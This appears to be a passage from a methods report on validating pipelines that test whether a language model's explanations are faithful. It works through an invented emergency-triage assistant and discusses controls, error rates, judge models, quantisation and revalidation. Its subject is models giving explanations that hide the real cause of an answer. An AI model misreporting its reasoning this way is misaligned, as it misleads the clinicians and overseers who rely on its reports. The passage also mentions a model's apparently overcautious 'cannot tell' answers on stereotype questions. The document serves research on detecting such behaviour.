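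1. A second model reads the explanation and picks out the key concept, in this case Bergman.
2. Another tool translates the activations from the moment the model was processing the question into words.
3. The explanation counts as faithful if Bergman appears in any of those translations.

When the answer was correct, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 48% for the smallest of the three Gemma models to 69% for the largest.

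NeuroFaith tests models' explanations of how they sorted news articles and legal provisions into categories. In the model's activations, it weakens each concept that the explanation cites, then checks whether the probability of the answer changes. The score is the share of cited concepts that affect this probability. (The printed formula counts a concept when weakening it makes the answer more likely, which is presumably a sign error.) On the legal provisions, explanations of correct answers averaged 95% for Mistral-7B but 53% to 59% for the Gemma models.

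The method makes several assumptions:

- **The concept is detectable.** If the tool fails to find Bergman, the model may have gone straight from the film to Sweden, or the tool may have missed him. For the articles and legal provisions, the researchers kept only cases whose concepts they could detect.
- **The researchers are looking in the right place.** They examine only part of the model's activations. Widening or narrowing that part changed the scores by about 10%.
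- **The second model reads the explanation correctly.** It did so 99.5% of the time on the two-step questions, but a discharge letter would be harder.
- **A concept that is present was used.** The film test needs this assumption. The version that weakens concepts does not.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, give a reason to doubt the last assumption. They compared the concepts active in five open models when the models answered directly and when they answered after a reasoning trace. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Cases where the two sets of concepts overlapped heavily were only 8% more likely than average to show a large fall, so the presence of a concept is a poor guide to its influence. Some of the concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. Like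 a test that deletes only cited facts, NeuroFaith would miss these omissions.

Bhan and colleagues also compared NeuroFaith with two older tests, using planted facts as Zaman and Srivastava did. NeuroFaith did better in six of nine settings, a modest advantage for a method that needs full access to the model. The comparison is subject to the same uncertainty about whether the planted facts were the model's real reasons.

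## How to validate a checking pipeline before use

A hospital can measure how often its check is wrong by running it on cases where the hospital has planted the cause of the model's answer. The hospital has to do this itself because most published tests do not report error rates. Clinicians can confirm that the test cases make medical sense, but they cannot label explanations as faithful. Even a fairly accurate check raises many false alarms, so it is better for estimating how common unfaithful explanations are than for warning a nurse about one patient.

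### An invented triage assistant

Suppose an emergency department wants to use a language model to help nurses decide who needs a doctor first. The assistant reads the nurse's note, recommends an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5, and gives a short explanation. The hospital also builds a pipeline to check the explanations:

1. A second model lists the facts in the note and marks the ones that the explanation gives as reasons.
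2. It writes one version of the note without the unmarked facts and another that only rewords the original.
3. The assistant answers each version 30 times.
4. Software flags the explanation if the recommended level is at least 20 percentage points less common when the unmarked facts are missing.

One patient is a 58-year-old man with a tight chest, and a letter from his GP says "likely indigestion". The assistant recommends level 4 and explains that the pain is mild and his oxygen level is normal. The pipeline flags this explanation because the assistant recommends level 4 in 21 of 30 answers to the reworded note, but in only 6 of 30 when the unmarked facts, including the letter, are missing.

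The hospital should first write down the claim it wants to verify. "The explanations are faithful" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the facts an explanation leaves out, taken together, change the probability of the recommended level by less than 20 percentage points. This claim covers only omissions, so the hospital would need a separate test for explanations that cite symptoms that made no difference.

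The hospital should decide what it will do with the result. For example, it might stop showing explanations to nurses if more than 15% of them are unfaithful. Numbers like this are judgement calls, and the hospital should choose them before it sees any results, since it will be tempted to adjust them afterwards.

### Cases with a known cause

To build positive controls, the hospital takes notes for which the assistant usually recommends level 2. It adds a GP's letter that plays down the problem and keeps the cases in which most answers move to level 4. In these cases, the letter must have caused the change. A tester then writes two explanations for each case, one citing the letter and one citing only the mild pain. The pipeline should pass the first and flag the second. This applies the idea of diagnosticity to the hospital's own notes.

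Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful explanations the pipeline flags, and specificity is the share of faithful ones it passes. Specificity is harder to measure, because an explanation citing the letter is faithful only if nothing else in the note had much influence. The tester can therefore use short notes that contain little besides the letter and routine details such as the arrival time. Real notes are longer and messier, so the pipeline may raise more false alarms on them.

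The planted causes should also vary in kind and strength. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used "known doses" to test a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. He trained two small models on medical advice, varied the share that was harmful, and checked how large that share had to be before the method detected a change. The hospital could similarly vary the strength of a planted cause with letters that say "certainly indigestion" or "possibly indigestion". The pipeline will detect a hidden fact more than 95% of the time if it lowers the share of level 4 answers from 70% to 30%, but only a little over half the time if the share falls to 50%.

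Without a planted cause, researchers have to judge a method's results against their expectations. Matton and colleagues tried their method on questions about social stereotypes, which earlier researchers had designed to provoke biased answers with innocent-sounding explanations. One question asks whether a rich man or a low-income man at a bake sale is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model cautious when the question mentioned wealth. This is plausible, but the case cannot show whether the method identified the cause correctly, because nobody planted it.

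### Cases where nothing should happen

Negative controls are tests that should show no effect. The hospital can ask the same question again, reword the note, or delete something irrelevant, such as the appointment reference number. Any effect the pipeline reports is a false alarm.

Some false alarms are unavoidable. If the assistant recommends level 4 in 70% of its answers to a note, and the hospital collects two batches of 30 answers, the share of level 4 answers will be at least 20 percentage points lower in the second batch about 6% of the time by chance. With batches of 50, this falls to about 2%.

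A pipeline that tested nine facts separately, with 30 answers per version, would raise at least one false alarm in about 43% of cases if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would be somewhat lower because all nine comparisons share the same original answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports this effect in a simulation of four equally good models. The six possible comparisons between them produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, against 26% for independent comparisons. Removing all the unmarked facts together avoids the problem of multiple comparisons, but it does not identify which fact mattered.

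### What clinicians can check

Software that edits medical notes makes mistakes that a clinician would notice. In one of Matton and colleagues' exam questions, GPT-4o deleted the ultrasound finding of a pelvic mass but left a question about what "this adnexal mass" had developed from. In another, it was supposed to remove the patient's gender but changed "man" and left "he" and "his". If the answer stays the same after an edit like that, the test doesn't show whether the answer depended on the information, because the edited text still implies it.

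*MedEinst* (2026) illustrates the work involved in checking such edits. The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions, edited to test whether a model changes its diagnosis when it should. Four experienced physicians answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 1,500 pairs, such as whether both cases were clinically plausible and whether the edit was minimal. They accepted 96.1% of the pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79. The researchers fixed or dropped the rejected pairs. If the unchecked pairs fail at the same rate, about 150 bad ones remain, which is tolerable for a benchmark this size.

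The hospital could also use a model to check every edit and clinicians to audit a sample. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a pipeline for software that matches patients to clinical trials. When the software rules a patient out, one model edits the patient's chart to remove the stated obstacles. Another checks that the edit removed them, left other relevant facts alone, added no new obstacle and makes clinical sense. The matching software then runs again on the edited chart. The researchers also use an audit by clinicians to adjust the final faithfulness score.

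Clinicians should also check whether the pipeline correctly identifies the reasons given in explanations. If the assistant writes "the pain is mild, although his pulse is raised", the software might wrongly mark the pulse as a reason for low urgency. To test this, several clinicians could mark the reasons in the same 100 explanations without seeing each other's answers or the software's.

| Question | Can a clinician answer it? |
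|---|---|
| Could a real patient have these findings together? | Yes |
| Does the explanation give the pulse as a reason? | Yes |
| Should the GP's letter affect the urgency level? | Yes, though clinicians may disagree |
| Did the GP's letter affect the assistant's answer? | No, this takes an experiment |

The last question is the one that decides whether an explanation is faithful.

### Whether a model can replace a clinician

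Reading explanations is slow, so the hospital will probably want a judge model to do most of it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether this is justified. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the others. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons.

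That test needs the same people to label every example, which hospital rotas make difficult. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its software repeatedly draws three human labels for each example, replaces one with the model's label, and measures agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if the software can show that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 examples are often enough.

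Researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), though part of that increase may come from having five chances to pass. A hospital should therefore expect to test several models and may find none good enough.

The test assumes that human judgement defines the right label. This is reasonable for checking whether an explanation gives the pulse as a reason, but not for checking whether the explanation is faithful, because a judge model could pass by matching the clinicians' guesses about faithfulness. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when people barely agree with each other, because the model then has little to match.

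### What 170 flags mean

Suppose the controls show that the pipeline has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It then checks 1,000 real explanations, of which 10% are unfaithful:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The pipeline is fairly accurate, but only 47% of its flags are correct, because faithful explanations outnumber unfaithful ones nine to one and some of them are flagged by mistake. Passes are more reliable, since only 2.4% of the explanations that passed are unfaithful, though only 10% of all explanations were unfaithful before the check.

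The hospital would see 170 flags and might conclude that 17% of the explanations are unfaithful, which is over its limit of 15%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical researchers have long used for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 10%

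The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 85% on real notes instead of 90%, the same 170 flags would mean that only 3% of explanations were unfaithful.

### How many controls the hospital needs

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If the hospital had measured the pipeline on 30 faithful and 30 unfaithful controls, the 95% interval would run from 0% to about 22%. With 300 faithful and 45 unfaithful controls, it would run from about 4% to 16%, which still includes rates above the 15% limit. With 1,000 faithful controls, 150 unfaithful ones and 3,000 real explanations, it would narrow to roughly 7% to 13%.

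In this example, the hospital gets the narrowest interval with about seven faithful controls for every unfaithful one, because most real explanations are faithful. Faithful controls are also harder to build.

The correction works even if unfaithful explanations are more common among the controls than in practice, but it assumes that the pipeline's error rates are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. In the study, judge models marked two other models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler rated each judge by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to the other model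 made the better model look clearly worse.

This number is also the denominator of the correction formula, so any error in the numerator has a larger effect as the judge gets worse. The triage pipeline's value is 0.70, which is comfortably high. But to compare two assistants, the hospital should measure the pipeline's error rates separately for each.

### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

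For questions that clinicians can answer, there is usually a better method. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes it. A judge model labels a large random sample, people label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the difference between them corrects the judge's overall result:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

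Suppose an LLM judge reads 5,000 explanations and finds that 30% mention the patient's age. In a sample of 200, the judge finds that 32% do, while clinicians find that 26% do. The corrected rate is 30 + (26 − 32) = 24%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for large samples, this correction gives more precise estimates than the sensitivity and specificity formula.

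However, the hospital cannot use this method to estimate how many explanations are unfaithful, because the method needs correct labels for a random sample of real explanations. The hospital has correct labels only for cases where it planted the cause, so it has to use the less precise formula and accept the assumption about error rates.

### Small groups and repeated questions

The overall rate may hide a problem in a small group. Suppose that 30 of the patients in the sample needed an interpreter, and the pipeline flagged the explanations for 10 of them, or 33%. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 51%, so the hospital could not tell whether the group's true flag rate is close to the overall 17% or three times as high.

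That interval uses Wilson's method, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend for small samples in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). The textbook formula gives a similar interval here, 16% to 50%, but it is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If the pipeline had flagged none of the 30, the textbook interval would be 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would be 0% to 11%. Even with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

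The number of answers can also make a study look more precise than it is. When Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 medical questions, they had 900 pairs of model and question, but these were not 900 independent observations. If a question contains many clues to the same diagnosis, deleting one is likely to leave all six models' answers unchanged. If the results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, then:

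effective number = 900 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 257

The margin of error would be nearly twice that of 900 independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct margin was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

When comparing models, it helps to test them on the same questions, because their results can then be compared question by question. Mandujano Reyes compared six models this way on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models seemed to differ in accuracy, but only three of those differences remained after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

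For the same reason, the 30 answers about one patient should not be counted as 30 patients. In Miller's example, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The triage pipeline needs enough repeats to detect an effect in each case, but the hospital should spend any remaining money on adding more patients to the test.

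### What to run live and what to sample

Sun counts the model calls for four of the tests that edit a model's written reasoning, and the other figures follow from how each test works.

| Test | Calls per explanation |
|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short, or replacing it with dots | 1 |
| Adding a mistake to the reasoning, or rewording it | 2 |
| Deleting each cited fact and asking once | About 6 |
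| The triage pipeline | About 64 |
| Removing every fact and asking 50 times | About 570 |

Sun also measures the compute needed to make a model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. This takes far more compute because every step needs a separate round of training.

For each patient, the triage pipeline needs 60 answers from the assistant and about four calls to prepare and check the notes. Checking 200 patients a day would take about 12,800 calls. If the hospital checked ten randomly chosen patients a day, it would need about 640 calls and would have 1,000 results in just over three months. It could also check more patients from small groups, such as those who need an interpreter, and report their results separately.

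Besides costing less, sampling avoids live warnings. More than half of them would be wrong, and busy nurses would soon learn to ignore them.

Some checks need less computation and could run for every patient. One call to a judge model could check whether the facts in the explanation appear in the note. The software could also display the diagnosis suggested in the GP's letter beside the recommendation whenever the explanation does not mention it. Neither check would show what caused the recommendation, but the second would make the nurse aware of the GP's suggestion.

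### Changes to the prompt or the training

The measured error rates apply to one assistant with one prompt and one set of settings. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such choices affect faithfulness, using Matton and colleagues' method on three models that are now old. The table shows scores on 20 MedQA questions, with 90% intervals in brackets. The best possible score is 1.

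| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then answer | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.14 to 0.44) | 0.14 (−0.13 to 0.44) |
| Answer, then explain | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.35) | 0.15 (−0.14 to 0.44) | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.70) |
| Explain, then answer in a separate step | 0.13 (−0.16 to 0.42) | 0.09 (−0.31 to 0.28) | 0.20 (−0.09 to 0.50) |

The intervals are too wide to support McMillan and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt has a substantial effect. They also recommend treating the prompt as a safety control. Answering first seemed to help the smallest model and harm GPT-4.1-mini, but either difference could be due to chance. Because every prompt used the same questions, comparing the scores question by question might have shown whether the differences were real, but the paper does not report that comparison.

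Training the models to follow instructions raised the score from 0.08 to 0.22 for the larger Llama model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the smaller one. The intervals for these scores overlap too. The researchers also suggest that the trained models may score higher because they write clearer, more consistent answers, rather than because their explanations are more faithful.

The study does not establish whether the hospital can safely change a prompt without revalidating, and it shows that 20 cases are too few to find out.

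### Compressed models

The evidence is stronger for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared six open-weight models with compressed versions of the same models. On average, faithfulness fell by no more than 3.9%, but one version of Qwen2.5-14B did far worse on a hint test:

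| Qwen2.5-14B | Hint test, logic | Hint test, health claims | CC-SHAP, logic | CC-SHAP, health claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90% | 94% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 8-bit (GPTQ) | 92% | 94% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 42% | 49% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The other 4-bit version of the same model, made with a different technique, scored 91% and 95% on the hint test. A hospital that relied on the average result, or on a test of a different compressed version, would have missed the problem.

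It would also have missed the fault if it had used CC-SHAP, a test based on Shapley values, which gave the faulty version a higher score than the original. At least one of the tests must be misleading here, which is a good reason to try a test on planted cases before relying on it to monitor changes.

Judge models would not have been a safe substitute for human raters. Wang and colleagues asked 48 people to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence, and had judge models rate the same explanations. The models' ratings mostly agreed with each other but had no statistically significant relationship with the people's ratings.

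### When to repeat the validation

The hospital should keep a fixed set of controls and rerun them whenever it changes the assistant's model, prompt or settings, or the pipeline's judge model. It should also rerun them on a schedule because, as Kaplan points out, companies update hosted models without renaming them.

Settings that seem minor can change a model's behaviour. Kaplan found that training one model on harmful advice barely changed its answers as long as it reasoned before answering, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. He studied behaviour, not explanations, but a hospital that turns down the reasoning setting to save money should assume that its earlier results may no longer apply.

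If a repeat test finds no change, the hospital should report how large a change the test could have missed. If the pipeline catches 80 of 100 unfaithful controls both before and after an update, its sensitivity could still have risen or fallen by about 11 percentage points. The hospital should also check each type of control separately. In Kaplan's experiments, the harm affected only some kinds of question, so an average over all of them would have hidden it.

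### What medical and educational guidance covers

In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe how they validated the algorithm. A developer could include a pipeline's error rates in that description, but the FDA does not ask for them there, and a product could meet every recommendation without anyone having tested its explanations.

Jiang and colleagues warn that even medical schools' established scoring sheets need fresh validation before they are used on a model's output. They suggest the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues as a template for a faithfulness section, but they found no existing test that is part of a scoring sheet and works on free text as a patient's case develops. Triage notes are free text, so the hospital would have little existing work to copy.

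For schools, the nearest equivalent is the EU AI Act, whose requirement for correct instructions does not cover the reasons given for each mark. A school could use the same kinds of control as the hospital. For example, it could tell the model to grade strictly, then check whether the pipeline flags explanations that attribute low marks to the essay instead.
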